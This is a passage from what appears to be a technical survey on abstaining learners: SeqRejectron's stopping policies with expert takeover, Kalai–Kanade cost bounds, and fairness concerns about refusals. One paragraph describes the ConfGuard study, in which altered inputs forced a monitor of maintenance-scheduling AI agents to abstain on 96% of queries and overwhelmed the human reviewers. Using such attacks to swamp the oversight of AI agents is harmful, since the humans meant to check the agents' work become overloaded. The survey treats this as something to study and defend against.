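If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution and the adversary fixes its injections in advance, both numbers can be of order √(dT), or about 1,400 for the same million rounds, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this tradeoff in general.

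When a learner chooses actions, its earlier choices affect its later inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in the test environment. It returns a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

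The SeqRejectron algorithm selects a small set of other policies that also match every training demonstration. The main policy continues only while all of them would take the same action. Applying Rejectron separately to each of H steps would multiply the data requirement by H². SeqRejectron avoids this factor by checking the whole sequence up to the first disagreement.

Goel, Pei and Wang tested an approximate version in which the expert takes over after the policy stops. A policy that never stops performs worse than the expert, and the table shows how much of that gap this arrangement closed.

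| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Part of this credit belongs to the expert, because the scores include everything it does after taking over. Choosing the comparison policies carefully made a large difference in Pendulum, but simpler rules did about as well in the other four tasks. The comparison policies also have to be able to disagree with the main policy. For the walker, near-copies of the main policy closed only 16% of the gap, while policies trained to disagree with it in test situations closed 51%. Committees of interatomic potentials have the same weakness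 when all their members make the same wrong prediction.

### Forced abstention

An adversary who can't cause errors may still be able to cause abstentions. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who deliberately trigger abstentions to overload whatever handles the rejected cases. *ConfGuard* (2026) measured the effect on a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. Inputs altered for this purpose made the system abstain on 96% of queries. The agent did nothing wrong, but human planners had to handle almost every query. The monitor's guarantee limits abstentions only on clean data, so the attack did not violate it.

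Theoretical guarantees are good for inputs that the adversary leaves unaltered. For example, an adversary who alters 20% of a test set can get those inputs rejected, but the PQ guarantee still limits rejections among the other 80%.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, also put a limit on the total cost. Each error costs 1 and each abstention costs a fixed amount α. The learner chooses where to abstain by minimizing its worst possible cost over all classifiers that fit the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost is at most

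α · (share of test inputs altered) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of 0.1, and the adversary alters 20% of the inputs. For intervals with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, the average loss is at most 0.026 with 95% probability. A learner that can't abstain could be wrong on every altered input. The bound's second term shrinks as d/n, faster than in PQ learning, because this guarantee doesn't separately limit how often the learner rejects ordinary inputs.

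The method also works for linear regression, where it runs in polynomial time if the weights and inputs are bounded. In the two-covariate example, suppose the second weight is known to lie between −1 and 1, and abstaining carries the same penalty as a squared error of 0.25. The smallest-norm model's squared error in predicting the mean outcome could then be as high as x2², so the learner should abstain whenever |x2| > 0.5. This keeps the loss to at most 0.25 however far the adversary moves an input. The guarantee doesn't require knowing θ*, but it does require a bound on the second weight, which the training data can't supply.

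These limits are of little use if the adversary controls most of the inputs, as in the *ConfGuard* test. A fixed penalty per abstention also ignores congestion, since a team that can review a hundred cases a day may not cope with ten thousand. *ConfGuard* notes that such an attack is at least easy to notice. It suggests, but does not test, limiting how often each machine can send cases to people.

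The refusals can also affect people who are not attacking the model. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) considers a model's owner who deliberately lowers its confidence for certain groups to deny them service. Even without bad intent, a learner that rejects unfamiliar inputs will more often refuse people who are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial gender classifiers that are highly inaccurate on photographs of dark-skinned faces. They advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even if that costs more, or not using machine learning at all.
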